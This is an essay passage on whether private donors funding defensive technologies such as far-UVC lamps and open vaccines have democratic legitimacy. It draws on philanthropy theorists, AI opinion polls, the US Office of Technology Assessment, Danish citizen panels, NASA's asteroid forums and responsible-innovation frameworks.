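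Few people seem to hold all three views. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, and a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association in which 90% of the 760 respondents were men. They also list the field's wealthy backers, including Buterin, who supported a $25 million AI safety programme at the Future of Life Institute. They worry that experts with an unusual view will decide for everyone else which risks are worth taking, though they don't claim that such a view must be false. A transhumanist and a neighbour may disagree, for example, about whether slower or faster technological progress is the danger.

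Defenders of the field gave two main replies. One was that every field over-represents some moral outlook. They argued that longtermists concentrate on a small area that others neglect, while other outlooks dominate nearly everywhere else, and that this division of labour benefits everyone. The other was that people do not need all three beliefs to reach similar conclusions. Anyone who thinks the future could contain a great deal of value, and that we ought to protect it, has reason to work against catastrophes.

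The reply about shared conclusions works well for much of d/acc. A Catholic nurse and a utilitarian programmer can both want better masks, and Cremer and Kemp agree that most people would want to avoid extinction. It works less well for anti-ageing medicine and brain-computer interfaces, which Buterin also supports, because people disagree about whether these would improve human life. The division-of-labour reply assumes that a moral community's influence is roughly proportional to something other than its members' wealth, but a community with several billionaires can specialise on a larger scale than a poorer one with many more members.

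People who agree about the danger may still disagree about the remedy. Someone who wants fewer flu infections might prefer paid sick leave to ultraviolet lamps, because sick leave helps with every illness and costs employers rather than schools. A donor who sets up a fund for technologies has already excluded that option. Part of Cremer and Kemp's criticism does not apply to Buterin, however. They object to proposals for global surveillance in the name of safety, and he has objected to the same thing for years.

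### Votes and appeals

The premise that the public has no vote on d/acc's grants and nowhere to appeal is nearly true, since the public bodies that can refuse a product cannot redirect the fund. In *Critical Dialogue*, Lechterman raises a different difficulty for Saunders-Hastings. American voters could elect politicians who would give the state a larger role in education or health care. If they don't, perhaps they have agreed to leave part of the work to philanthropists. By the same reasoning, voters have accepted d/acc's funders, since a legislature could tax these donors more heavily or run its own programme on airborne disease.

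Saunders-Hastings answers that a national election is too blunt to count as the consent of a particular community, and that people who live with philanthropy in their schools and hospitals do complain about it. She also denies that anyone can settle in advance which matters are public, because the people concerned make a matter public by treating it as public. For example, the name on an art gallery looks like a private matter, but not when it is the name of the Sacklers, the family behind the opioid OxyContin.

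This makes voting on grants harder to defend, because the relevant public may not exist yet when a grant is made. Research on far-UVC involves a few laboratories, and the parents who might object to its use in a classroom have never heard of it. An appeal in year five to somebody who could still change the programme would help them more than a vote in year one.

Donors do answer to public opinion to some extent. Larry Kramer made this point to the political theorist Rob Reich while president of the Hewlett Foundation, and Reich replied in Boston Review's *Democratic Standards for Philanthropy*. Reich agreed that reputation can hold a foundation to account but thought this unwelcome, because a foundation that fears for its reputation will avoid projects that might fail. He sees freedom to fail as one of the few good reasons to have foundations.

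### Which decisions belong to the public

*Philanthropy in Democratic Societies* (Bernholz, Cordelli and Reich) describes philanthropy as an exercise of private power that has political importance. That importance is a reason to ask for some justification, but theorists differ over how much is needed.

Lechterman (2022) argues in *The Tyranny of Generosity and How we Can Tame it* that whether private giving is objectionable depends on the good it provides. He thinks societies should collectively provide some goods, such as basic education, poverty relief and police protection, because citizens need them to be free and equal. Donors who take over such goods privatize a decision that belongs to everyone, even if they provide the goods well. He welcomes private giving for discretionary goods, such as art and religion, because it lets people who lose elections still pay for things they value.

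Protection from a pandemic looks much more like police protection than like art. The more Buterin's supporters present their work as a matter of survival, the more it resembles the goods that Lechterman reserves for public control. Anti-ageing research looks more discretionary, so his test would give donors more freedom to fund it, even though people disagree most about values there. A donor could therefore be criticised for funding masks because they are too essential, and for funding longer lives because they are too controversial. Lechterman softens his position in *Critical Dialogue*, where he says he would judge particular services by their relation to basic rights and would not close whole sectors to donors. Research on a new vaccine would probably pass because it doesn't reduce the health department's authority, but a private vaccination service that replaced the department might not.

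Reich is more generous to donors. In an extract in Marginal Revolution's *Rob Reich on philanthropy and what foundations are good for* (2013), he gives two reasons why foundations might support democracy. They can weaken "government orthodoxy" by letting more people define and fund public goods, and they can take long-term risks that companies and elected officials avoid. He later said he preferred the second reason, which he calls the discovery argument, because ordinary people's donations might provide variety without foundations.

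The discovery argument suits d/acc's research grants well. A donor pays for an uncertain trial of a lamp, and if the lamp works, public bodies decide whether to install it. Reich still calls foundations "plutocratic," but he thinks their influence on policy is acceptable when citizens and officials come to approve of the innovations. He admits he does not know whether foundations take enough bold risks to earn their privileges. His argument gives less support to a donor who keeps paying for a proven technology, or who releases a design so widely that no public body ever has to approve it.

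### Three complaints that need different remedies

The epistemic version of the objection is that a narrow group will misjudge what other people need. Critics who hold only this version would have no complaint if a donor funded a nasal spray against colds and a perfect survey would have shown that most people wanted exactly that spray. Better information can answer this objection, and sometimes the narrow group has the better information, as the scientists who said that Covid was airborne did.

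The procedural version of the objection holds even if the guess turns out to be right, because the people who will use the spray still had no say. Bringing in more donors doesn't necessarily fix this. Lechterman, reviewing Saunders-Hastings's book, reports her view that "giving circles", in which middle-class donors pool their money and decide together, are "highly deliberative aristocratic" bodies rather than democratic ones. Ethereum holders who debate grants may be in the same position, however fair their debates are, since most of the people breathing the filtered air will not be among them. Lechterman would spread influence further by giving every citizen a voucher to donate. Richer people could buy more, but each extra voucher would cost more than the last.

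Even if a citizens' assembly chose the spray, that would not satisfy the relational version. In *When Philanthropy is Uncivil*, Chiara Cordelli (2021) argues that people are wronged simply by depending on someone else's private will for something they need, even if that person is generous and never changes their mind. Her argument comes from Immanuel Kant's account of life without public institutions, where people might be peaceful and kind, but each would be at the mercy of what others privately judged to be right. She compares large-scale philanthropy to rule by a well-meaning colonial power, which may provide everything its subjects need but still has no authority to act in their name.

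Cordelli thinks depending on the state, as most people do, is different from depending on a philanthropist. The state has a duty to provide, and officials must answer for breaching it, whereas a philanthropist may stop giving. Citizens also support one another through taxes, while the recipient of a billionaire's gift can never reciprocate.

Buterin has a better answer to Cordelli than most philanthropists do. A laboratory can follow an open vaccine recipe without having to ask or thank anyone, which removes much of the dependence she describes. Some dependence remains, because viruses change and somebody must pay for the next version. Open recipes also don't help people with a disease that no donor has noticed, who still depend on a donor's attention.

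Saunders-Hastings raises a related worry about paternalism in *Philanthropy and Democracy* (2022), an interview on the Examining Ethics podcast. A donor acts paternalistically by trying to influence people for their own good in a way that treats their judgement as inferior. Giving a homeless person soap instead of the money to buy it is a familiar example. But she exempts a gift of vaccines to a country that has trouble obtaining them, since cash would not get people what they want. Clean air in a station probably qualifies too, because no passenger can buy it alone.

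### What surveys show about pace and control

Opinion polls might reveal whether a narrow group is misjudging what the public wants, and most of the recent ones concern AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,140 American adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC (AP-NORC). The survey ran from 24 to 28 September 2026 and had a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Sixty-four per cent thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a figure of 63% for February.

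Elections have not produced the policy that this majority seems to want. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Trump has resisted slowing AI down because he fears that China would gain an advantage. His election gives him authority that no poll confers, but he disagrees with most Americans about how fast AI should develop.

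Pollsters have also asked who should be in charge. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults that the Future of Life Institute published, asked who should decide whether and how to develop AI at or above the level of human experts. In March and April 2025, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle asked another 2,000 adults a question about trust for *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (2026). Fox News asked voters about oversight, and Fathom's *AI Governance* reports which groups people trust to govern AI.

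| Survey | Question | Leading answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette | Who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI? | International scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, with technology companies fourth |
| Sargent and colleagues | Whom would you trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI? | "None of the above", then multinational and public-private partnerships |
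| Fox News | Who should oversee AI? | Technology industry 28%, state governments 26%, Congress 24%, the president 11% |
| Fathom | Whom do you trust to govern AI? | Independent experts 71%, technology companies 61%, federal agencies 51% |

Technology companies come first in one survey and fourth in another, probably in part because the surveys offered different answers to choose from. Fox News describes voters dividing their support among the industry and various politicians, and the choices it reports include no scientific body. In the Bryson Gillette survey, respondents who knew the least about AI's abilities preferred the companies, while those who knew the most preferred international scientists. Sargent and colleagues interpret "none of the above" as a sign that many Americans have not yet formed a view. They did not offer private donors as an answer, so their survey does not directly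 measure whether people would accept d/acc's funders.

The figures on pace are more consistent, and they count against any funder's claim that the public is impatient for faster AI. They do not count against d/acc in the same way, because someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might welcome secure software and virus detectors that arrive before the danger does, or might want no new technology at all.

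In Buterin's nine polls, respondents preferred delaying advanced AI to letting one body monopolize it. Nielsen also points out that Buterin's followers tend to want alternatives to state-run money, so their dislike of central control was to be expected. The professional surveys avoid that bias but cover only Americans, while open designs spread across borders. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that people in Southeast Asia are the most optimistic about AI and the most trusting of their own governments to regulate it.

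A poll cannot make a donor's decision procedurally legitimate. Respondents choose between answers that somebody else wrote, usually without hearing from anyone who would lose from the result, and nobody is bound to act on what they say. A donor could still use a good survey to find out that a project is based on a mistake about what people want.

### Answers on the donors' behalf

The simplest defence is that a gift coerces nobody. A donor cannot fine or imprison anyone, so they don't need the kind of authority a lawmaker needs. But taxpayers often contribute to gifts without choosing to. If a donor who pays tax at 40% gives $10 million to charity and deducts it, their tax bill falls by $4 million, and others must make up the money or do without it. The economist Christopher Coyne compared setting up a foundation to buying an expensive car. Reich replied in Boston Review that, if so, Coyne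 should call for an end to the tax incentives.

People can also be pressured without being coerced. Saunders-Hastings told Examining Ethics that the Gates Foundation had offered to support American states applying for federal education grants if they adopted its priorities for school reform. The states were free to refuse, but they needed money, so the foundation helped to set public policy. She suggests limiting tax deductions to unrestricted gifts. This would reduce donors' leverage, but it would also penalise gifts with conditions that protect the public, such as Balvi's insistence on open source. For a research grant to a willing laboratory, the defence that nobody is coerced largely succeeds against the procedural complaint, but it does not answer Cordelli, who never claimed that the donor uses force.

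Donors can also point out that funding one technology does not legally forbid any other, but it can draw scarce specialists away from the alternatives. Suppose that forty researchers in a country can run good trials on airborne infection, and a large fund hires twenty-five of them to study lamps. Only fifteen are then left to study ventilation, at least until the money attracts newcomers. Schools that have just installed lamps may also be reluctant to pay for new air ducts. Saunders-Hastings has a similar concern that large gifts with conditions can close off options before the public has considered them.

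How much this matters depends on how much money the field has in total. Reich observed that the Gates Foundation's grants of about $3 billion a year were tiny compared with US public spending on schools, which was more than $600 billion. A donor of that size cannot crowd out much of the school system, but $500 million may be a large share of all the money for preventing colds. The defence of private choice is stronger where independent funders back rival approaches.

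Elected governments also choose badly, and Reich gives examples from research and arts funding. American politicians attacked the National Endowment for the Arts over an award for Andres Serrano's photograph *Piss Christ*, and the Senate passed a bill to end nearly all of the National Science Foundation's support for political science. A private donor could have ignored both campaigns. Many Americans also doubt that government can handle AI. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63% of registered voters lack faith in the federal government's ability to regulate it properly, and in the AP-NORC poll 39% trusted neither party to handle it well.

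People who distrust the government haven't thereby consented to be governed by somebody else. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65% of Americans think the government has done too little to regulate AI, so many of those who doubt its ability may still want it to act. Voters also can't remove a donor who chooses badly, as they can a government. Cordelli says that philanthropists may be effective, but that only a democratic government can be legitimate.

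When a government badly fails to do what justice requires, she thinks rich people acquire a provisional duty to fill the gap through their giving, in a way that helps public institutions recover. She also thinks they should share the decisions with representatives of the likely beneficiaries, as full participants rather than advisers. Lechterman similarly holds that private bodies standing in for a government take on some of its democratic duties. Government failure therefore gives donors a reason to act, but also obligations that d/acc's funders have not generally accepted. A donor who pays to monitor sewage for viruses would come closer to meeting these obligations by training the health department's staff than by building a separate private network.

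The last defence is that there may be no time to deliberate before acting on a danger. Lechterman accepts private help in emergencies if it is temporary and prepares for public control. Buterin's gift to India's Covid relief fund in spring 2021 meets the emergency condition, since people were dying while he arranged it. The money he set aside in January 2026 is harder to count as emergency help, because he means to spend it over several years. A citizens' panel that met for four months while the first grants went out would delay nothing and could still influence most of the spending.

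Believing in urgency is also convenient for donors, because it gives them more discretion. Cremer and Kemp quote the philosopher Toby Ord's remark that once "we" have steered humanity to safety we will have time to think, and they ask who "we" are. Their question suggests that someone other than the donor should confirm the danger, especially before releasing anything that can't be withdrawn, though it doesn't show that the danger is unreal. The argument from urgency is most convincing for things like cheap rapid tests, where delay leads to deaths and people can stop using the product if it disappoints them.

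### Speeding up compared with banning

The procedural complaint is weaker against a donor who speeds up a technology than against anyone who tries to ban it. A ban ends other people's work by force, so only a public authority can properly impose one. People also seem to react differently to private attempts to promote projects and private attempts to block them. Nielsen quotes Buterin's account of an experiment in which Gitcoin let donors pay to reduce the money going to projects they disliked. Many participants hated it. Buterin concluded that groups find it much harder to respond collectively to harms than to benefits, and that this is why even quite democratic organisations often leave decisions about harms to a central board.

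Still, nobody can recall a published design the way a legislature can repeal a ban. For a technology that is both open and dangerous, the decision to accelerate might therefore need wider approval than the decision to ban, the reverse of the usual order.

Misjudgement may also be as strong an objection to acceleration as to prohibition. Cremer and Kemp doubt that anyone can reliably predict, years ahead, which technologies not yet invented will be safer than others. They see no reason to think that speeding up some technologies and slowing down others is more feasible than a simple ban, and they cite the 1976 convention against hostile weather modification, which appears to have curtailed research. Nielsen agrees that people are quite good at giving up dangerous technologies, citing asbestos and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. But a ban also requires prediction, because lawmakers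 must guess what benefits they are giving up, and a mistaken ban can be far worse than a wasted grant.

Cordelli's complaint is the stronger one against acceleration. People who come to rely on a donor's technology may depend on the donor's continued interest, whereas those living under a ban can campaign to change the law.

The two also differ in how soon the losers find out. A company knows at once when the government bans its product, and it can hire lawyers. People who will lose out from an accelerated technology often learn of it only when it is in use. California's farmworkers had little reason to protest while engineers were still designing the tomato harvester. Their advocates eventually sued a public university over its use of public money, a claim they could not have made if a private donor had paid for the machine.

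## Technology assessment by legislatures and citizen panels

California's farmworkers might have protested in time if somebody had studied the likely effects of the tomato harvester while engineers were still designing it. Technology assessment is meant to make such studies routine. A public body commissions a study of what a technology is likely to do, and to whom, and gives the results to people who can still act on them.

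Countries have organised technology assessment in different ways. The US Congress set up an office of experts, Denmark consulted panels of ordinary citizens, and Dutch researchers worked with the people designing the technology. In each case, those who received the advice were free to ignore it.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett complained that "faceless technocrats in long, white coats" were making decisions that belonged to Congress. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020), committees that wanted expert advice often had to ask the scientists who had thought up a programme and would spend the money if Congress approved it. d/acc has a similar problem, since the people best able to judge a far-UVC lamp are often those who want a grant to study it.

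Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to provide early indications of the good and bad effects of technologies. Its mandate covered technologies the government might support and those it might regulate, so the office could advise on what to speed up as well as what to restrain.

A study by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) usually began with a request from the chair of a congressional committee, according to a fact sheet from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, decided whether to approve the study; OTA's last *Annual Report to the Congress* (1996) calls this board a "unique and vital element". Staff then brought together an advisory panel of outside experts and interested parties with differing views, gathered evidence, and sent drafts out for review. The finished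 report set out several options and their likely results but did not recommend one. That left the choice between values to politicians whom voters could remove, whereas a d/acc donor who commissions a study of lamps makes that choice personally.

The office took years to earn trust. By 1977 its first director had resigned, the board's Republican vice chair had quit, and a newspaper columnist was accusing Senator Edward Kennedy of taking the office over. Board members also had their own aides working inside it. *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, attributes the office's recovery to the board stepping back from hiring staff and choosing advisory panels.

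In 1984 the Pentagon asked the US Office of Technology Assessment to withdraw a paper on missile defence, and the office refused. In the paper, the physicist Ashton Carter had concluded that a near-perfect defence in space was too remote a prospect to base policy on. Promoters of missile defence call it a defensive technology, and the office, a public body with no stake in the programme, had assessed whether it would work as one. No d/acc institution is comparably independent of its funders.

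Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, when it had around 200 staff and a budget of $22 million. It had produced about 750 reports and papers. Critics called its reports slow, expensive and sometimes biased. They also argued that other bodies could do the work, and *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* quotes a Republican policy committee's view that the Congressional Research Service could probably take over many of its duties. Some critics thought the office gave the public too few ways to contribute and dealt inconsistently with ethical questions. The Federation of American Scientists blames its closure on a lack of demand, saying that too few members of Congress used it. Since committee chairs made most of the requests, ordinary members may have had little reason to defend it.

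The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, has taken over part of the role of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). The Bipartisan Policy Center notes in *Congress Needs the Office of Technology Assessment* that the GAO did not begin this work until seven years after the OTA closed. The GAO completed 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, and in 2019 it opened a science and technology team with plans to grow from 49 analysts to 140.

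On 29 October 2026 five representatives, four Democrats and one Republican, introduced a bill to create a separate Congressional Office of Technology. Earlier bills of this kind failed. Will (2026) reports in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* that the office would have to answer questions within two weeks and coordinate with the GAO, but that the bill provides no money. In the sponsors' joint statement, *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026), Sean Casten asks how many revolutionary technologies Congress has failed to fund in favour of dead ends. He evidently sees assessment as a way to choose what to accelerate.

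Three weeks later, a group of think tanks and academics asked congressional leaders for $20 million to restart the OTA in a *Coalition Letter* (2026) published by the R Street Institute. Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so it could reopen the office by funding it. The signatories think the GAO and the Congressional Research Service have the wrong culture and mission for the job. They also complain that Congress depends for technical facts on industry and the executive agencies it is supposed to check, much as Bartlett said 63 years earlier.

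A two-week deadline would address the complaint about slowness, but it would probably sacrifice what made the older reports useful. Staff can find out within two weeks whether a lamp produces ozone, but that is hardly enough time to assemble people who disagree about lamps, let them argue, and work out what each policy would lead to.

### The Danish consensus conference

The OTA's panels gave seats to experts and organised interests. The Danish Board of Technology, which parliament set up in the mid-1980s, gave the central role to people with no expertise. It held its first consensus conference in 1987, on genetic engineering in industry and agriculture.

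The board chose a subject that parliament would soon have to deal with, and appointed a planning group whose members held different views on it. It then advertised for volunteers or, in later years, wrote to a random sample of residents. Interested people sent a short letter about themselves, and the board picked about fourteen who differed in age, sex, education, occupation and region.

The panel read a briefing paper and met for two weekends, during which it wrote its questions and helped choose the experts who would answer them. The conference lasted three or four days and was open to the press and the public. The experts answered the questions, and the panel cross-examined them. The panel then withdrew to write its report, agreeing on as much as it could, and read it aloud. The experts could then correct factual errors but could not change the conclusions. The board sent the report to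 members of parliament.

It matters a great deal who chooses a panel's questions. A panel on airborne disease that could set its own agenda might first ask why the money was going to lamps and not to sick pay. An advisory group given a list of lamp projects to rank cannot easily raise that question.

The panel at the 1987 conference opposed public funding for genetic engineering of animals, and parliament left such work out of the country's first biotechnology research programme. Citizens thus influenced a decision about which technology to accelerate before the money was spent. Such a direct effect was unusual. Most verdicts entered debates that many other people were also trying to influence, and nobody can say how much difference they made.

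A panel of fourteen is also very small. If one Dane in ten holds a certain view, a randomly chosen panel of that size will include nobody who holds it almost a quarter of the time. Defenders of the format reply that a panel is meant to find out what people conclude after hearing the arguments, and that it does not need to mirror the population. This is reasonable, but the panel may never hear an argument that none of its members would think of.

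The Danish parliament did not have to respond to the citizen panels, and the Danish Board of Technology, which organized them, depended on public money. In 2011 the government decided to stop funding the board, which continued as a private foundation.

### Acting before a technology sets

The 1987 panel met early enough to influence a research budget, but early advice has a difficulty that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it cheaply but don't know what it will do. By the time they know, factories, jobs and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was an early British royal commission on the motor car, which worried most about the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads.

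Collingridge did not expect better forecasting to solve this dilemma. He advised people to prefer technologies whose mistakes they could discover quickly and correct cheaply, and to keep alternatives available. A city that followed his advice would fit lamps in a few schools, improve the ventilation in others, and compare infections before buying anything in bulk. A d/acc fund could follow it by supporting at least two rival approaches to each problem.

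Open publication complicates the dilemma, because Collingridge assumed that a young technology is easy to control. The decision whether to publish a method of editing viruses may be the only chance to control it, so any assessment has to come before that decision.

Constructive technology assessment, which Arie Rip, Johan Schot and other researchers developed in the Netherlands from the 1980s, responds to the dilemma by making assessment part of the design process. An analyst studies the field and writes scenarios of how companies, users, regulators and critics might react to one another. Representatives of these groups discuss the scenarios with the engineers, who then change the design, and they can repeat the exercise as the technology develops. In a workshop on far-UVC lamps, a cleaner might ask who will climb up to wipe them, and a ventilation engineer might ask what happens to the ozone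 they produce in a room with sealed windows. In response, the engineers could lower the lamps or add a sensor that switches them off, and at that stage they would only have to revise the drawings.

The Dutch workshops differ from ordinary product testing because they let participants discuss with one another how a technology should work and where it should be used. Cooper (2023), in *Bridging Deliberative Democracy and Deployment of Societal-Scale Technology*, observes that OpenAI let ChatGPT users approve or disapprove of individual answers but gave them no way to hold such a discussion about the system. However, the developers in the workshops usually remain in charge. They will often accept a change such as a sensor, but they rarely come prepared to abandon the lamp altogether.

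### Citizens and asteroids

In November 2014, NASA held two citizen forums on protecting Earth from asteroids. This problem suits d/acc unusually well because almost everyone wants the protection and nobody disputes what the threat is.

NASA started a programme to find dangerous asteroids and asked outsiders for ideas. One response came from ECAST, a network of universities, science museums and policy researchers that organises public deliberation. *How Would You Defend the Planet From Asteroids?* (2023) is an account by Mahmud Farooque, who coordinated the network, and Jason Kessler, who ran the NASA programme. ECAST offered a pilot for less than $200,000. NASA chose a cooperative agreement over an ordinary grant so that it could influence the design.

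NASA used that influence. The network's social scientists began with broad questions about the asteroid programme, and some NASA managers found these questions provocative. At the time, scientists were arguing over a planned mission to bring an asteroid, or a piece of one, into orbit around the Moon. Kessler's team decided to ask how to capture an asteroid but not why. Participants therefore compared ways of flying the mission, and nobody formally asked them whether NASA should fly it.

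*Informing NASA's Asteroid Initiative* (Tomblin, Worthington and colleagues, 2015) reports that the organisers advertised in the press, on social media and on Craigslist to recruit participants, and received 286 applications in Phoenix and 180 in Boston. They favoured groups that were scarce among the applicants, such as older people, and gave low priority to space professionals and enthusiasts. Participants received $100 each. Ninety-eight people attended in Phoenix and 88 in Boston, although another count in the same report is three lower.

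Tomblin and colleagues consider the participants a close match for the two states except in education, but their appendix shows other gaps. About 12% of participants called themselves conservative, compared with 40% of Americans in a poll the appendix cites. In Boston, 36% of participants had a graduate degree, about twice the state's share, and only 3% were 65 or older. These gaps could easily affect opinions about government spending or international bodies.

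Participants sat at tables of six to eight with a trained facilitator. For each topic they watched a short video, discussed the options, sent questions to NASA's experts, and then voted by anonymous ballot. They spent 90 minutes on how to find asteroids and another 90 on how to deflect them.

To find asteroids, the US could keep its existing telescopes for $10–20 million a year, add more on the ground for about $50 million a year, or launch space telescopes for several hundred million dollars each. Eighty-eight per cent of participants ranked space telescopes first. Only three of the 27 tables asked whether there would be enough money or where it would come from, and Tomblin and colleagues concede that they cannot tell how much participants weighed the cost against other uses of the money. A d/acc funder with a fixed budget would have learned little from this vote about what to give up.

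The organisers asked participants which deflection methods they would accept in ten scenarios that varied the asteroid's size, the warning time and the odds of a collision. Participants could choose several methods for each. On average 62% accepted a nuclear explosion, and just over half accepted ramming the asteroid with a spacecraft. Support for the nuclear option ranged from 39%, when a huge asteroid had a one in ten chance of hitting in 50 to 100 years, to 86%, when one up to a kilometre wide would probably hit within four years. Some participants refused it in every case. Most reluctantly treated nuclear weapons, which Buterin counts as favouring offence, as a last-resort defence. Their judgement changed with the size of the danger, so no fixed list of defensive technologies could capture it.

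Participants also voted on who should be in charge, and again they could choose more than one answer. Here are the results for finding asteroids and for one that might strike within four years:

| Who should lead | Finding asteroids | Responding to a four-year threat |
|---|---|---|
| A partnership led by the US | 61% | 50% |
| An international group that includes NASA | 57% | 62% |
| Private industry | 35% | 10% |
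| NASA alone | 28% | 18% |
| A new US office | 26% | 20% |

The ballot also offered the international scientific community as a choice. The card's best example was the B612 Foundation, a non-profit planning a privately financed space telescope, which was about the closest thing on the ballot to a d/acc donor. For finding asteroids, 26% chose this option in Phoenix and 53% in Boston. For deflecting them, support across both cities was between 16% and 19%. Participants seem to have been more willing to let private money fund the search for asteroids than to let it decide which ones to deflect. The cards may have encouraged this view, since they included a warning that companies and a foundation like B612 might not answer directly to the public.

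That winter, NASA was deciding whether its mission would capture a whole small asteroid or pick a boulder off a larger one. Seventy-six per cent of forum participants preferred the boulder (91% in Boston and 62% in Phoenix), partly because they thought the technique would be more useful for defending the Earth. The organisers had brought the forums forward so that NASA would have the results in time. The participants' preference was not one of the formal criteria, but NASA's leaders asked for a summary, and in 2015 they chose the boulder.

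Lindley Johnson, NASA's planetary defence officer, told Farooque and Kessler that the public's support was not the deciding factor but may have pushed the boulder option "over the threshold". He had expected the participants to choose it because he considered it the more logical option. One participant had remarked that NASA seemed to want this answer. The forums therefore show that an agency will listen to citizens who agree with it, but a panel that rejected the agency's preference would have been a better test of influence.

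Unless an office is responsible for organising public deliberation about technology, it depends on individual officials wanting it. NASA cancelled the asteroid programme in 2017 and held no more forums of this kind. Farooque reports that other federal agencies have since paid for larger ones but have not used them to make decisions about their programmes. Kessler thinks the 2014 forums depended on a budget, support from the top of NASA, and someone inside the agency willing to take the risk.

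### How much power each format hands over

In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) offer a scale called Democracy Levels for comparing such arrangements. It measures how much of a decision an authority has handed to a democratic process when it could have acted alone. They designed the scale for AI companies and regulators, but it works for any body that can give away some of its power, including a charitable fund. The examples in this table are hypothetical.

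| Level | What the democratic process does | A fund for cleaner air |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | Managers choose the projects |
| L1 | Informs the decision | A citizen panel recommends ventilation, and managers may fund lamps anyway |
| L2 | Writes a decision that takes effect unless the authority amends or vetoes it by rules fixed in advance | The panel picks the projects, and managers can remove only those that fail a published safety test |
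| L3 | Makes a binding decision | Managers must fund any project on the panel's list that is feasible |
| L4 | Starts automatically and binds | Every grant above $5 million goes to a panel |
| L5 | Also sets the rules for its own use | Panels and other elected or randomly chosen bodies decide which grants need a panel |

By these definitions, the Danish conferences and the NASA forums both belong at L1, though the Danish panels had more influence over the discussion because they wrote their own questions. Constructive technology assessment is at L0 when only developers and organised interests attend, and reaches L1 if a representative group of citizens joins them. The OTA does not fit the scale well, because its expert panels were not a democratic process but they advised an elected legislature.

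Giving a panel more power is not always an improvement, and Ovadya and colleagues warn that an authority that binds itself to an uninformed or unrepresentative panel may lock in a bad decision. They place the rulings of Meta's Oversight Board on individual posts at L4, although Meta did not design the board to represent its users. They think the case for sharing power is strongest when a decision substantially affects outsiders who cannot easily avoid those effects. Lamps in a station meet that description, but a laboratory study of the same lamps does not, so L1 or even L0 may be enough for the study.

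### What d/acc's funders could copy

A citizen forum is cheap by the standards of these funds. ECAST's price of under $200,000 is less than half a per cent of the $45 million or so that Buterin set aside in January 2026, and 0.04% of Intercept's $500 million. The time a forum takes is a more serious drawback. The NASA project needed seven months to reach its first forum, and the organisers thought another month of preparation would have spared participants some confusion. That would be too slow for responding to an outbreak, but a fund that plans to spend its money over several years could wait that long.

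Funders could copy the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) by putting opponents on the same panel and publishing options with their likely consequences. They could also let citizens write the questions and help pick the experts, as the Danes did, and hold the meeting before choosing between lamps and ventilation. The OTA's troubles in 1977 suggest that the donor should not appoint the panel or have staff working inside it. None of this requires a new law. If funders promised to reply in writing to each recommendation, they would give the panel more than Danish citizens could demand from parliament.

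Voters could remove the members of Congress whom the OTA advised, and a fund cannot reproduce that link to voters. Moving to L2 or L3 would make up for some of this, as long as the donor writes the commitment into the fund's rules and cannot cancel it after an unwelcome verdict.

It is also harder to say whom the panel should represent. Danish panels came from the country whose parliament would decide, whereas people anywhere can build a lamp from an open design. A panel in Copenhagen has no standing to accept a risk for schoolchildren in Lagos. For lamps, the answer may be a local panel wherever somebody wants to install them, with the design still shared freely. Local panels don't work for research that is dangerous as soon as it is public.

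Funding is the other difficulty. The US and Danish governments both got rid of their assessment bodies by ceasing to fund them, and a donor could do so more easily. To prevent this, the donor would have to provide several years' funding at the start, with no conditions on what the panel concludes. Buterin's gift to the Future of Life Institute had such terms, and an assessment panel would need the same freedom to disagree with him.

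## Responsible innovation and public influence on research funding

Responsible innovation aims to change how a fund's managers work, whereas an advisory panel sits outside the fund and the managers can ignore its conclusions. Its supporters want funders and researchers to consider what an invention might lead to, question their own reasons for wanting it, listen to outsiders, and change their plans in response to what they learn. British research councils and the European Union have tried versions of it, so there is some evidence on whether it affects which projects get funded.

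### Four questions for a funder

Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten, researchers at British universities, published the best-known framework for responsible innovation in 2013. They argued that the usual idea of responsibility is weak because it mostly deals with blame after something has gone wrong. If nobody could have foreseen the harm, there may be nobody to blame, and by then people may depend on the technology, as Collingridge warned. The framework therefore gives scientists and funders four duties while the work is under way.

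Anticipation means asking what else might happen if a project succeeds. A funder of far-UVC lamps might ask whether schools would stop repairing their ventilation. The aim is to consider several possible futures instead of relying on a single forecast. Buterin's *My techno-optimism* gives an example of the danger of relying on one. In the 1970s, forecasts that a growing population would exhaust the Earth helped to inspire China's one-child policy and forced sterilizations in India.

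Reflexivity means asking why the funder wants the technology and what the funder takes for granted. For example, it may have assumed, without discussion, that colds are a problem for engineers to solve. Under the framework, institutions should examine such assumptions in public, because others cannot check an examination done in private.

A funder that takes inclusion seriously asks who is missing from the discussion and whether participants can question the purpose of the work or only its details. NASA's asteroid forums would only partly meet this standard, since participants discussed how to capture an asteroid but not why.

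Responsiveness concerns what would make the funder change its plans, and who could bring that about. The other duties achieve little without it, because a fund could write careful scenarios, admit its biases and consult a well-chosen panel, and then still spend all its money as planned.

The framework leaves the decision with the funder. A fund could carry out all four duties and stay at L1 on the Democracy Levels scale, where the public informs a decision that someone else makes. This makes the framework easy for a private donor to adopt, but it leaves in place the objection, which Cordelli shares, to donors having the final say, however conscientious they are.

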